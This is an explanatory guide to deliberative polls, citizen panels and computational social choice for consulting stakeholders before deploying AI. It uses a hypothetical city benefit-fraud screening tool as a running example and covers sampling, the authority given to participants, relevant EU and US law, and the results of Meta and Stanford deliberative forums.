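# Methods for eliciting stakeholder values before deploying AI systems

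## What eliciting values means and the three kinds of method

Eliciting stakeholder values means asking the people with a stake in an AI system what matters to them about it, and why, before an organisation builds or deploys it. Stakeholders include the system's operators, the staff who use it and the people it makes decisions about. The affected people are those who bear its effects, whether or not they use it or had a say in it. Some organisations consult stakeholders because they expect this to produce a better or more acceptable system, others because they think people ought to have a say in what will affect them. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) traces both motives through several decades of work on public participation. Most of the methods are older than AI systems. Political scientists, economists and mathematicians developed them for planning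 disputes, policy questions and elections.

Suppose a city is considering an AI tool to screen applications for income support. Caseworkers now read every application and pick some to investigate, which can mean demanding bank statements or visiting the applicant's home. The tool would score each application for the likelihood of error or fraud, and caseworkers would investigate those with high scores. Applicants want their money on time and resent being under suspicion. Caseworkers would welcome having fewer files to read, but not having to justify every disagreement with a score. Taxpayers want the money to reach the people entitled to it and nobody else. Officials want savings they can defend at the next budget. These groups overlap, since applicants also pay taxes and a caseworker may once have claimed benefits. Amsterdam has built and tested a similar welfare algorithm.

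### Values, preferences and interests

In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value as what a person or group "consider important in life". This definition is broad enough to include clean air, good manners and morning tea. For a consultation, it helps to also require that a value be something the person would give as a reason. For example, an applicant who objects that a computer cannot know why her income jumped in March is giving a reason, and the value behind it is something like a fair hearing.

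A preference is a person's ranking of, or choice among, the options put to them, so it depends on what those options are and what the person knows about them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) distinguishes values, which are what people really care about, from preferences, which rest on their current understanding of the options. For example, a caseworker may prefer using an AI tool until she learns that she must write a justification each time she overrules it. Her preference then changes, though she values her professional judgement as much as before.

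An interest is something that is good for a person, whether or not they ask for it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), a philosophical paper on what AI systems should follow, includes health, shelter, nutrition, education and autonomy among the components of well-being. The city can learn much about interests without consulting anyone, for instance by checking how many applicants fall behind on rent when a payment is late. But an interest doesn't determine what should happen. For example, an applicant may benefit from an unnoticed overpayment, but that benefit doesn't entitle her to keep it.

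A single person's values, preferences and interests can differ. An applicant might value privacy but prefer the tool because the alternative on the form is a home visit, while their main interest is getting paid within a fortnight.

A survey of preferences can miss most of the values behind them. Suppose the city sends residents a questionnaire with three options: keep the present system, use the tool, or use the tool with a caseworker checking every high score. Most people choose the third option. One applicant chooses it because she trusts her caseworker to listen, a caseworker because it protects his judgement, and a taxpayer because it sounds cheaper than lawsuits. The city learns which option most people prefer, but not why. If officials later cut the checking time to three minutes a file, the applicant would lose her reason for agreeing, but the taxpayer might not. Nobody could have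 predicted that difference from the questionnaire.

Some preferences are also open to doubt even when the city records them accurately. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* points out that people sometimes want things that harm them, and that they hold preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. They also adapt their preferences to hardship. An applicant who has been through years of intrusive checks may tick "no objection" because she has stopped expecting anything better. Better information solves only part of the problem, since a well-informed taxpayer can still want claimants to find the process humiliating.

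In 2011, San Francisco's school district began asking families to rank the schools they wanted and using an algorithm to satisfy those rankings as far as places allowed. In 2018 its board voted to redesign the system, which had served neither of its goals of diverse classrooms and equal access to good schools. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, interviewed parents and read the district's policy documents to find out why. Families could rank as many of the 72 elementary schools as they liked, but they couldn't explain their rankings. A parent without a car, in an area without a school bus route, might list the nearest schools first, and the ranking would look the same as one from a parent who liked those schools best. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted strong programmes in under-resourced neighbourhoods, so that children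 could get a good education without leaving their communities, but families couldn't express that demand by ranking the existing schools.

The San Francisco algorithm matched pupils to school places without machine learning. Robertson and Salehi accept that collecting preferences can build trust where the people concerned have roughly equal power and resources. Benefit screening is far from meeting that condition, so their warning still applies fairly well to the city.

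Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, often treat values and preferences as the same thing. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither define nor describe values, and 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them. These figures are approximate because two readers of the same paper disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether it defined values. The sample also started from four papers on training AI systems from human feedback, so it provides little evidence about how public bodies consult people.

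*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) takes a more moderate position, which is probably the right one for a consultation. On this view, people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence about a value but not the value itself. Asking about values in the abstract doesn't solve the problem, because almost everyone gives the same answer. In *What Do We Want From AI?* (2026), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, John P. Nelson notes that everybody supports fairness until they have to say what is fair in practice. Applicants and taxpayers in the city would both endorse fairness, so the city needs a method for finding out what each group thinks fairness requires of this tool.

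### Three kinds of method

The names of these methods are unreliable. In *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter of a 2020 OECD study, Česnulaitytė reclassified five "citizens' assemblies" as juries or panels because of how they actually ran. It is safer to distinguish the methods by their inputs and outputs.

**A deliberative forum** measures the opinions of a large sample of people before and after they are briefed on an issue and discuss it. In the best-known version, the deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample, send them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to talk in moderated small groups and question competing experts. Then they ask the original questions again. The city would learn what share of residents supported the tool before and after hearing how it works. The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the design in 1988 because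 he was dissatisfied with ordinary polls, which record people's first impressions of issues they have had little reason to study. *Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, reports the first one, held in Manchester in April 1994, when 301 people from a national British sample discussed rising crime. Organisers have since run more than 150 in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling?*, which describes the shifts in opinion as the conclusions the public would reach if it had the chance to become better informed. That is an inference from one sample and one set of briefing materials, so its reliability depends on the quality of both.

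In a **citizen panel**, a small selected group hears evidence over several sessions and writes recommendations with reasons. Organisers usually choose members by sortition, a lottery balanced so that the group resembles the population. The panels in Česnulaitytė's data average 34 people and about four days of meetings, compared with 226 people and less than two days for deliberative polls. A panel in the city might accept the tool on condition that no applicant loses money before speaking to a caseworker, which nobody had thought to put on a questionnaire. Two people invented the method separately. Peter Dienel, a German, thought up the "planning cell" in 1969 or 1970 and first ran one in 1971, according to *Peter C. Dienel*, an obituary by Ned Crosby (2007). Crosby conceived the citizens' jury in Minnesota in 1971 and first ran one in 1974, and he heard of Dienel's work only when Dienel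 wrote to him in 1985. Crosby was writing a dissertation on social ethics when he conceived the jury, and he wanted a process that would strengthen both reason and empathy among citizens, according to *our history* by the Jefferson Center, which he founded.

**Computational social choice** collects many individual judgements in a fixed form, such as rankings or pairwise comparisons (questions that ask which of two cases to favour), and combines them using an explicit rule. The result is a ranking, a rule for deciding future cases, or a set of acceptable options. Participants don't need to meet. The city could show several hundred people pairs of imaginary applications, ask which one in each pair deserves a closer look, and use the answers to decide which applications to investigate first.

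The parent discipline, social choice theory, took its modern form in 1951, when the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining rankings can meet a handful of modest conditions at once. Computer scientists later took up the subject and have held a regular workshop on it since 2006, as *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) records. Its application to AI decisions dates from the late 2010s. On a website called Moral Machine, 1.3 million people made some 18 million pairwise comparisons about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used these to build a model of the voters' collective preferences that could choose in dilemmas no voter had seen. More recently, researchers have applied the theory to chatbots, which developers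 train on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue that where those people disagree, the training amounts to a voting rule, whether or not the developers chose one. However, Baumeister, Berker and colleagues (2026), who are specialists in the field, concede in *Computational Social Choice* that after 25 years, studies that develop and deploy a mechanism in a real setting are still the exception.

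Deliberation and aggregation come from rival traditions. Theorists of deliberation object that a ranking treats people's views as fixed, when people learn and change their minds, and that experts have usually drawn up the options before anyone votes. Practitioners of aggregation reply that discussion does not scale. Delgado and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had participants train models to decide in their place, because nobody can vote a hundred times a day on where resources should go. Both points are sound, and which matters more depends on whether the city wants to settle one large question or thousands of small ones.

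### Why timing matters

What people can change depends on when someone asks them. AI projects differ and their stages overlap, but the city's project would run roughly as follows.

| Stage | What the city settles | What participants can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the problem | Whether the trouble is fraud, honest error, slow payment or too few staff | The purpose, and whether an AI tool has any part in it |
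| Specifying the system | What the tool predicts, from which data, and who acts on the score | The goal, the data, the caseworker's role |
| Building and testing | The model, the score that triggers an investigation, the acceptable error rate | Thresholds, safeguards, conditions for release |
| Deployment | Which offices use the tool, and what applicants hear about it | Notices, training, appeals |
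| Operation and review | Whether to keep, alter or withdraw the tool | Repairs, or withdrawal once harm has appeared |

The later someone objects to the project's purpose, the harder it is for the city to act on the objection. The city can in principle cancel at any stage, but each stage adds contracts, staff and reputations that depend on going ahead. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made a related complaint in 1972, which Friedman and colleagues quote. He wrote that an ordinary person might ask "Do we need these things?", while technologists ask what electronic wizardry will make them safe.

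Most consultation on AI has come late. All 80 published projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed let stakeholders shape the user interface, but only eight involved them in order to shape the system's scope and purpose. None offered a no-build option, meaning an explicit choice that the system should not exist. This is partly because the search looked for AI projects, so it was unlikely to find any whose participants had persuaded the designers not to use AI. But the reviewers' interviews with 12 researchers and practitioners support the finding. Interviewees said that management targets, legal mandates and funding cycles often left only the manner of deployment open to discussion.

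The tool does not exist yet at the framing stage, so the city cannot tell applicants how often the tool will wrongly flag them, and people may approve or reject something quite different from what the city eventually deploys. The obvious remedy is to ask again once test results are in, but fewer than a quarter of the projects in the review went back to the same participants even once.

Anyone who runs or judges such a process needs to know what each method reveals about people's values beyond the options they pick from a list. They also need to know when the result is a reason not to start building a system (non-development) or to halt work already under way (abandonment). A hostile majority in a forum, a split panel and a set of rankings that no rule can reconcile are different kinds of evidence, and any of them may come from a bad briefing, a missing fact or a design that the city could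 still change. Conflict that remains after the city has addressed these problems is irreconcilable disagreement, which is the strongest candidate for a reason to make either decision.

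## Setting the question, choosing the participants and fixing what the answer will decide

Before anyone debates the benefit-screening tool, the city has to decide what to ask, whom to ask and what it will do with the answer. A careless choice on any of these can hide strong opposition, even if the city runs the forum, panel or vote well.

### The question

A project team that has already sketched a tool tends to ask "How should this system work?" Participants can then request a caseworker's check, a higher threshold or a plainer letter, but someone who thinks the city shouldn't score claimants at all can only leave or ask for the mildest version. The team could instead ask "Under what circumstances, if any, should the city use this system?" Participants can still raise the same design points, as conditions for using the system, but they can also answer "none". Citizens' juries in Australia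 and the UK have used similar wording.

Readers can easily skip over "if any", so the no-build option also needs its own line on the ballot and its own page in the briefing. Suppose 30% of residents oppose the tool outright, and the ballot offers only the tool with or without a caseworker's check. Opponents who vote will choose the check as the lesser evil, and the city will record that every voter supports some version of the tool, just as it would if nobody had objected.

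The briefing also needs to describe the "no tool" option. It might mean that caseworkers keep reading every file, with the current delays and home visits, or that the city spends the money on more caseworkers or a shorter form. If the briefing doesn't say which, each participant will compare the tool with a different imagined alternative.

If officials worry that people will reject a system that doesn't exist yet because of a few headlines, the city should brief participants well and ask them again once test results are in. If the elected council has already made a final decision to approve the project, the city should tell participants so and ask them how the system should work. It can't then cite their answers as evidence that residents wanted the tool.

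San Francisco's school rankings show that a closed list of options can fail even when the list is long. Robertson and Salehi trace the system's failure to three assumptions that proved wrong: that each family has fixed preferences over the available schools, that these preferences contain everything relevant about the family's values and needs, and that some combination of these preferences reflects what is best for everyone.

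Parents formed their school preferences while choosing, drawing on school tours, scattered websites and other parents' advice. White, well-off parents said that their peers strongly favoured a few schools reputed to be the best, and these were often the schools with more white, well-off pupils. Many parents who had struggled to form a list then staunchly defended it as the best reflection of their child's interests. Asking people to commit to a ranking may therefore harden tentative opinions.

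The rankings also left out much of what families needed, such as the better neighbourhood schools that the African American Parent Advisory Council wanted. Families with money could leave for private schools, but an applicant for income support has no alternative, so a form that leaves out her objection does her more harm.

As for the common good, Robertson and Salehi point out that schools would have stayed heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice. The district gave priority to children from areas with the lowest-performing schools. Most of these children got their first choice, but many still enrolled in under-served schools. A better matching algorithm could not have fixed this, because the problem was treating satisfied preferences as the goal.

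A "none of these" option would have let San Francisco's parents reject the existing schools but not propose better ones. Robertson and Salehi suggest letting families say how much they care about factors such as distance or language programmes, asking for their views on the priority rules, and holding public discussions about both. They did not test these ideas. The equivalent for the city would be to let residents help write the options before anyone votes.

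Public agencies rarely have a procedure for considering whether to build an AI system. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Situate AI Guidebook* that most toolkits for responsible AI assume someone has already decided to develop the system. The improvements these toolkits prompt tend to leave the underlying technology unchanged. The researchers worked with 32 people from four US public agencies and three community advocacy groups to write 132 questions for deciding whether, and under what conditions, to go ahead. Of these, 52 concern the tool's goals and intended use, 38 its social and legal setting, 18 the data and model, and 24 the organisation that would run it.

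Several questions would suit the city. What evidence is there that the problem exists and that technology could fix it? Do the agency and the community want the same thing from the tool? If the tool worked perfectly, what problems would that create elsewhere? The last question is especially useful because it covers problems that would remain even if the tool were accurate. For example, a flawless fraud score might still scare eligible people out of applying.

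Accuracy is often the problem, though. Michigan's unemployment agency used an AI fraud detector for more than two years before finding that it had falsely flagged over 90% of its cases. Someone who helped write the guidebook described how agency leaders asked for an algorithm to help decide whom to investigate for fraud, almost the same project as the city's. The technical team tried to talk the leaders out of it because the tool would have flagged many innocent people for a highly intrusive investigation.

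In the process that Kawakami and colleagues propose, a facilitator chooses the topics and attendees, and notes where the attendees disagree. The facilitator then writes a report with the group's recommendation, the reasons for it, any follow-up tasks, and the main counter-arguments with a response to each. The agency publishes the report and invites comments. An early design required everyone to agree on the recommendation, but participants called this impractical and unnecessary. Dropping the requirement was probably wise, since a group that must reach consensus has a motive to leave its objections out of the record.

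The guidebook is mainly for an agency's own staff, so the people the tool would affect may see the reasoning only after the staff have formed a view. There is also no evidence yet that the guidebook stops bad projects, because the agencies were still planning pilots when the study came out. These agencies may not be typical, since only four of the 19 the researchers approached took part.

### The participants

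Choosing participants requires knowing where the system will be used. In *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026) surveyed 112 papers on AI agents for social good and found that 73% specified no geographic setting. Only 13% of papers on institutions and social policy specified one, compared with 37–40% of those on health or the environment. The survey relied on titles and abstracts, so some projects may have had an intended location that it missed. The city knows where its tool would operate, so it can invite the general public, the affected people, organised representatives, or a mixture.

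The general public pays for the tool, and any resident may need income support one day. A random sample also gives everyone an equal chance of a seat, which makes it hard for the city to fill the seats with its supporters. But most residents will never receive a score, so they can easily accept a risk of error that falls on others.

Applicants know what a late payment or a home visit does to a household. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) argues that when projects lack the knowledge held by the people they affect, they rest on technocratic or elite perspectives and fail. The same applies to caseworkers, who know which parts of a file mislead a newcomer. But applicants share an interest in avoiding investigation, and taxpayers can fairly ask for a say in how the city checks claims.

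Organised representatives, such as a welfare-rights group or a caseworkers' union, have seen hundreds of cases and can work through a technical annex. Kawakami and colleagues included 11 community advocates for this kind of knowledge. Organised representatives will also still be there in two years to check whether the city kept its promises, and they can criticise the benefits office without worrying about their own claims. The main drawback is that most applicants never chose them, and officials may invite the agreeable ones. Birhane and colleagues describe an extreme precedent from the 1920s, when the British Empire ruled parts of Africa through local chiefs and used the appearance of participation to claim legitimacy. Letting the organisations nominate their own delegates would reduce the risk of officials selecting only agreeable representatives.

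To decide whether to use the tool at all, the city needs to hear from both the public and the applicants, but a random sample of residents may include no applicants. If applicants make up 4% of adult residents, the probability that 30 independent random picks include none of them is 0.96³⁰, or about 29%. In general, if a group makes up a share *p* of a large population, the probability that a random sample of *n* people includes nobody from it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bottom row of the table uses the average size of a deliberative poll in the OECD's data.

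| People drawn at random | Expected number of applicants | Chance of none | Chance of one or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.2 | 29% | 66% |
| 100 | 4 | 2% | 9% |
| 226 | 9 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

These figures assume that everyone accepts the invitation. If applicants accept half as often as other residents do, perhaps because they can't spare the time or distrust the city, they make up about 2% of those willing to come. The chance that a panel of 30 contains none of them then rises to about 54%. For a group that makes up 1% of residents, such as applicants with a particular disability, the chance of having none is 74% even when everyone accepts.

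A larger sample makes it likely that some applicants attend, but it doesn't measure their opinion well. With nine applicants, the 95% margin of error on the share who oppose the tool is about 33 percentage points. An ordinary random sample would need 2,500 residents to include 100 applicants, and the margin would still be about 10 points.

**Stratified sortition** removes the risk that a random draw will leave benefit applicants off the panel. The organisers invite several thousand residents at random and ask those who are willing for details such as age, education, district and experience of benefits. They then draw the panel by lottery from these volunteers, using quotas for each category to match the population. On a panel of 30, the applicants' share is 1.2 seats, so the quota guarantees only one. That person has to speak for all applicants in front of 29 people who may never have claimed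 benefits. The organisers can also balance only the characteristics they ask about, and few people will disclose on a form that the city once investigated them for fraud.

**Oversampling** gives a small group more seats than its share of the population. With eight applicants on a panel of 30, no applicant has to argue the group's case alone. To estimate what all residents would think, the city would weight each applicant's vote at 0.15 and everyone else's at about 1.31. If all eight applicants oppose the tool and the other 22 members support it, support is 73% by a simple count and 96% after weighting. The weighted figure may be a good estimate of public opinion, but it gives very little weight to the people the city made an effort to include. The city should publish the applicants' votes separately and decide beforehand whether their opposition alone can stop the project.

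Separate panels help when one group has reason to be quiet in front of another. Two of the frontline workers whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed suggested that staff meet alone first, agree on their concerns and then present them to managers and developers. One said that social workers argue well for their clients but not for themselves. The same worker wanted attendance to be compulsory, because busy staff would skip a voluntary meeting and those who came would be self-selected.

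The city can't compel applicants to attend, but it can pay them and cover travel and childcare. It can also have an outside body recruit them and keep their names confidential, so that nobody fears a complaint will reach their claim file. In separate panels, taxpayers and applicants don't have to answer each other's reasons, so the city would still need a joint session to learn whether they still disagree after doing so.

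### The authority

Before people agree to give up several weekends, they deserve to know whether they will be giving advice or making a decision. The Democracy Levels framework in *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much power the organisation in charge has handed over. It is modelled partly on the autonomy levels for self-driving cars. In this framework, a democratic process starts with a constituent population and a remit, which sets out the decision to make, and ends in a decision. Applied to the city, the levels would look roughly like this.

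| Level | What the democratic process does | What it could mean for the city |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Officials approve the tool themselves |
| L1 | Informs the decision | A panel makes recommendations and officials interpret them |
| L2 | Specifies a decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a predetermined procedure or set of criteria | The panel's conditions become policy unless the council rejects them on grounds it listed beforehand |
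| L3 | Makes a binding decision within its remit, if it is feasible | A "no" from the panel ends the project |
| L4 | Starts automatically when a stated condition arises, and binds | Any proposal to score claimants triggers a panel |
| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes run | Residents' bodies control the triggers and the rules |

Many public bodies choose a duty to reply, which falls between L1 and L2. The city might promise to answer every recommendation in public within three months, either accepting it or giving reasons for refusing. Formally this is still advice, and the framework has no separate level for it, but a written refusal gives journalists, councillors and the participants something to challenge. L2 is stronger mainly because a recommendation takes effect if officials do nothing, whereas under a duty to reply it does not.

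Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving participants a high level of power can bind an organisation to a poor decision if they were badly informed or unrepresentative. A panel with a 29% chance of containing no applicants shouldn't make the final decision on how the city treats applicants. The organisation also has to be able to bind itself. A council may have no legal power to hand a decision to a panel, though it could resolve in advance not to sign a contract without the panel's agreement.

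A panel's level of authority can differ from one decision to another, and it can have a time limit. The city could let a panel veto the tool for two years but only advise on the score that triggers an investigation. This division seems sensible because the council can revisit a refusal later, and nobody will have lost money to a faulty score in the meantime. But it assumes that the present system is tolerable. If slow payments are already causing evictions, refusing a tool that would speed them up also harms people.

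Consulting stakeholders without first fixing what their answers will decide invites the charge of "participation-washing", a term Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) use to warn AI developers in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They describe three kinds of participation. Participation as work includes the unpaid labelling people do when they classify photos to pass a website's security check. Participation as consultation takes place in short projects that end when the designers have what they need. Participation as justice involves long partnerships for mutual benefit. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) describes the partners in such a relationship as communities who "co-determine if and how a model should be built". Most organisations offer consultation at best. Sloane and colleagues note that where cities require workshops for planning approval,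 the workshops can become performances in which experts ignore what people tell them.

Birhane and colleagues apply the charge to efforts that are participatory only in name, that organisers carry out badly, or that use people's voices for aims the organisers had already fixed. They quote Sherry Arnstein, who devised the "ladder" of citizen participation. She called participation without a redistribution of power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless" because it lets those in charge claim they considered every side while only some sides benefit. On this view, a badly designed consultation may be worse than none, because the city can use it as evidence of consent.

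The best reply is to make commitments before the results are in. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for policymakers facing AI systems, recommends terms of reference that fix the deliberation's scope, timetable, authority and limits, along with a map of stakeholders and the reasons for including them. It also recommends a charter of rules with fallback procedures, and a log of arguments and judgements. The city could add the exact wording of the question, the grounds on which it may reject the answer, and a freeze on contracts until it has replied. It should publish all of this before it recruits anyone, and also write down which result would make it stop. If officials can't name one, they aren't really offering the option not to build, and they should ask only about design.

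Commitments like these address the complaint about fixed aims fairly well, provided that someone outside the city can check them. They do less about power, because up to L3 the city still decides when to hold a process and what its remit will be. It could keep every promise and never ask about its most controversial tool. A well-run panel also does not create the lasting partnership that Sloane and colleagues have in mind. Birhane and colleagues are concerned that organisations will treat participation as a substitute for democratic government and regulation, and promises about a single panel cannot resolve that concern.

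### What the law requires

Neither EU law nor US federal guidance requires an organisation to offer a no-build option, and the duties to consult anyone are weak. The main EU provision, Article 27 of the AI Act, requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they deploy it. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance (Springlex, *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, 2024). Systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits count as high-risk under the Act, so the city's tool would probably qualify.

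The assessment must cover the process the tool belongs to, how long and how often the city will use the tool, the groups it may affect, the risks to them, human oversight, and what happens when something goes wrong, including how complaints are handled. Agent Liability EU offers deployers a checklist of these items. The article does not require the city to speak to the affected groups. The Act's preamble says only that deployers could involve representatives of those groups where appropriate.

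The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of the duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for this class of system, so as of December 2026 it does not yet apply. Older guides, including that checklist, give the earlier date. For systems already in use by 2 December 2027, the duty generally begins only when their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The regulation also lets deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessments and instructs the EU's AI Office to supply a template questionnaire. These changes will save work, but they also make it easier for an official to complete the whole assessment without meeting an applicant.

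Data protection law goes a little further, and it already applies. Article 35(9) of the General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation carrying out a data protection impact assessment to seek the views of the people whose data it will process, or of their representatives, "where appropriate". This is probably the closest thing in EU law to a right for the city's applicants to be heard before deployment, but the words "where appropriate" leave the city a good deal of room to decide against consulting them.

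The current US guidance, memorandum M-25-21 from the White House budget office, binds federal agencies but not cities. It replaced the Biden administration's M-24-10 in 2025, and the Federation of American Scientists describes it as more flexible, leaving more to each agency. Agencies must complete an impact assessment before they deploy "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The assessment must record the potential effects of using the AI and of not using it. Small pilots approved by the agency's chief AI officer are exempt from the minimum safeguards, so an agency may try a tool on real applicants before it has finished the assessment.

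According to FairNow, a compliance vendor, the memorandum recommends usability testing as a way to consult the public. A usability test can show whether a caseworker understands the score or an applicant understands the letter, but it doesn't give either of them a chance to say that the agency shouldn't use the tool.

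## Running a large deliberative forum

The city could hold a deliberative poll to find out what residents in general would think of the benefit-screening tool once they understood it. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several on AI with Meta. The one in October 2023 asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how AI chatbots should behave. It is a good example because its organisers published detailed recruitment figures and results.

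### The steps

Organisers first recruit a sample that resembles the population. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a forum for which the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in 2023. Of these, 5,476 were interested in joining an online discussion. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and kept the other 1,502 as a control group. About 39% of those invited took part. The organisers then weighted the answers so that each national sample matched its country on characteristics such as age, gender and education.

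This sample fell somewhat short of the random one the method calls for, because YouGov's panels consist of people who have signed up to answer surveys. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. Weighting can correct for a shortage of young men, but not for a shortage of people who dislike technology and ignored the invitation. Chang and colleagues conclude that the results generalise to each country's population, which is probably too strong. The city could do better by drawing addresses at random and paying people to attend.

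Participants take the first survey before they see any briefing. In 2023 they rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), or chose "don't know". One proposal was that chatbots should use a person's past conversations to improve the service, even if that person isn't told.

The next step is to brief the participants. Democracy Technologies, a news site that observed the 2023 forum, describes a 50-page pack on how chatbots work and what the groups would discuss. An advisory committee checked the materials, which gave arguments for and against each proposal. The city's committee should include a welfare-rights group as well as the benefits office, since each will notice what the other leaves out.

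The participants then met by video for about three hours on each day of a weekend. Stanford assigns people to small groups at random, as *DeliberationBench* (2026) notes, so allies are unlikely to end up together. The 2023 forum had 166 groups of about ten. Moderation software ran a queue of speakers, limited each turn to 45 seconds, prompted quiet people to speak, stepped in when someone was uncivil and moved the group on to the next proposal. Nobody asked the groups to reach agreement, so participants could keep or change their views in private.

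Each group also agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answered them in a plenary session. Finally, participants took the original survey again.

Simulating a forum with language models would be cheaper, but the results so far are poor. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares simulated participants with the real ones in a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll. Even when built from real respondents' survey records, the simulated participants reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor the way those opinions later changed.

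### What the before-and-after difference measures

The difference between the two surveys shows how far attendees' opinions moved, but not why. Suppose support for the city's tool falls from 60% to 45% over a weekend when the local paper reports that a similar tool wrongly stopped a disabled woman's payments. Some of that fall would have happened without the forum. Answering a survey can also change people's opinions by getting them to think about the subject.

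The control group helps with both problems. Its members answer both surveys but receive no briefing and join no discussion. The organisers then subtract the controls' change from the participants' change:

net shift = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

If support among the city's controls falls from 60% to 54%, the forum accounts for only nine of the 15 points.

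The table shows how much this matters, using 2023 results. The last three columns give changes in the average rating on the 0–10 scale.

| Proposal and country | In favour, before → after | Participants | Controls | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user (Brazil) | 42% → 30% | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| The same proposal (US) | 44% → 34% | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |
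| Use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them (Spain) | 75% → 88% | +0.83 | −0.16 | +0.99 |
| Rely mainly on sources from the user's national organisations (Germany) | 42% → 51% | +0.48 | −0.53 | +1.01 |
| Make chatbots as human-like as possible, even if the user is not informed (Germany) | 17% → 15% | −0.69 | −0.50 | −0.19 |

In the last row, most of the change also occurred among Germans who never attended, and the net shift was not statistically significant. Without a control group, the change would have looked like a clear effect of deliberation. In the row above, more than half of the net shift comes from a fall among the controls rather than from a change among participants.

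The control group is also imperfect. About 74% of the controls completed the second survey, but only 39% of those invited to the forum attended, and people willing to give up a weekend may differ from the rest. German participants and controls already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the forum began. Subtracting the controls' change from the participants' change removes any fixed gap between the groups, but this works only if both would have changed by the same amount without the forum.

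Of the 144 comparisons, covering 36 proposals in each of four countries, 30 showed a statistically significant net shift in opinion. Chance alone would produce about seven. The forum therefore changed opinions, but in roughly four out of five comparisons any change was too small to detect. The organisers reply that an unchanged opinion is also informative, because participants kept it after hearing the counter-arguments.

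### What the forums on AI found

In 2023, support for using past conversations without telling the user fell in all four countries, by between 7 and 11 percentage points. By the end, between 78% and 88% of participants were in favour of using them if users knew about it and could delete their history. The largest rise in support for any proposal was in Spain, where the share who wanted human-like chatbots went from 38% to 54%.

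The other three countries stayed divided on that question. After deliberation, 40% of Germans wanted human-like chatbots and 45% did not, while Americans favored them 43% to 39%. Participants also remained split over letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots, with about 37% in each country in favor and between 43% and 51% opposed.

Meta and Stanford held another forum in October 2024, with 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. A further 1,033 people formed the control group, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). The 19 proposals concerned AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user as well as answering questions. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the Stanford centre that houses the lab, reports that participants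 wanted users to choose actively whether an agent remembers their past behaviour, instead of the agent remembering it by default. It also reports that they were less comfortable with agents completing tasks in ways the user could not see.

The same summary reports that more people came to agree that AI agents save companies time and make people more creative, and that fewer thought proactive agents are intrusive. It also reports that the claim that AI will make people feel less lonely lost approval, although it had gained between 6 and 11 points in Germany, Spain and the US a year earlier. Opinions can evidently move in opposite directions when different populations discuss somewhat different systems.

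In November 2025, 503 people in the US and India took part in an industry-wide forum on AI agents, along with six companies (Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal). Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes the direction of the results but doesn't give percentages. The people surveyed favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones, but became more open to these uses if, for example, the user had to approve the final action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing.

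The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports exact figures for a separate Meta forum that month on AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees. The following changes are among 319 US participants, before subtracting any change among controls.

| Proposal | In favour, before → after | Opposed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces and schools should set their own rules for the glasses | 63% → 80% | 21% → 9% |
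| The glasses should capture only what the user tells them to | 73% → 86% | 9% → 3% |
| There should be no rules on using the glasses in public | 36% → 24% | 48% → 65% |
| The glasses should always be processing and decide for themselves when to capture | 18% → 16% | 55% → 73% |
| The glasses should work out what to capture but ask first | 41% → 46% | 29% → 33% |
| There should be no rules on using the glasses in private | 47% → 45% | 36% → 41% |

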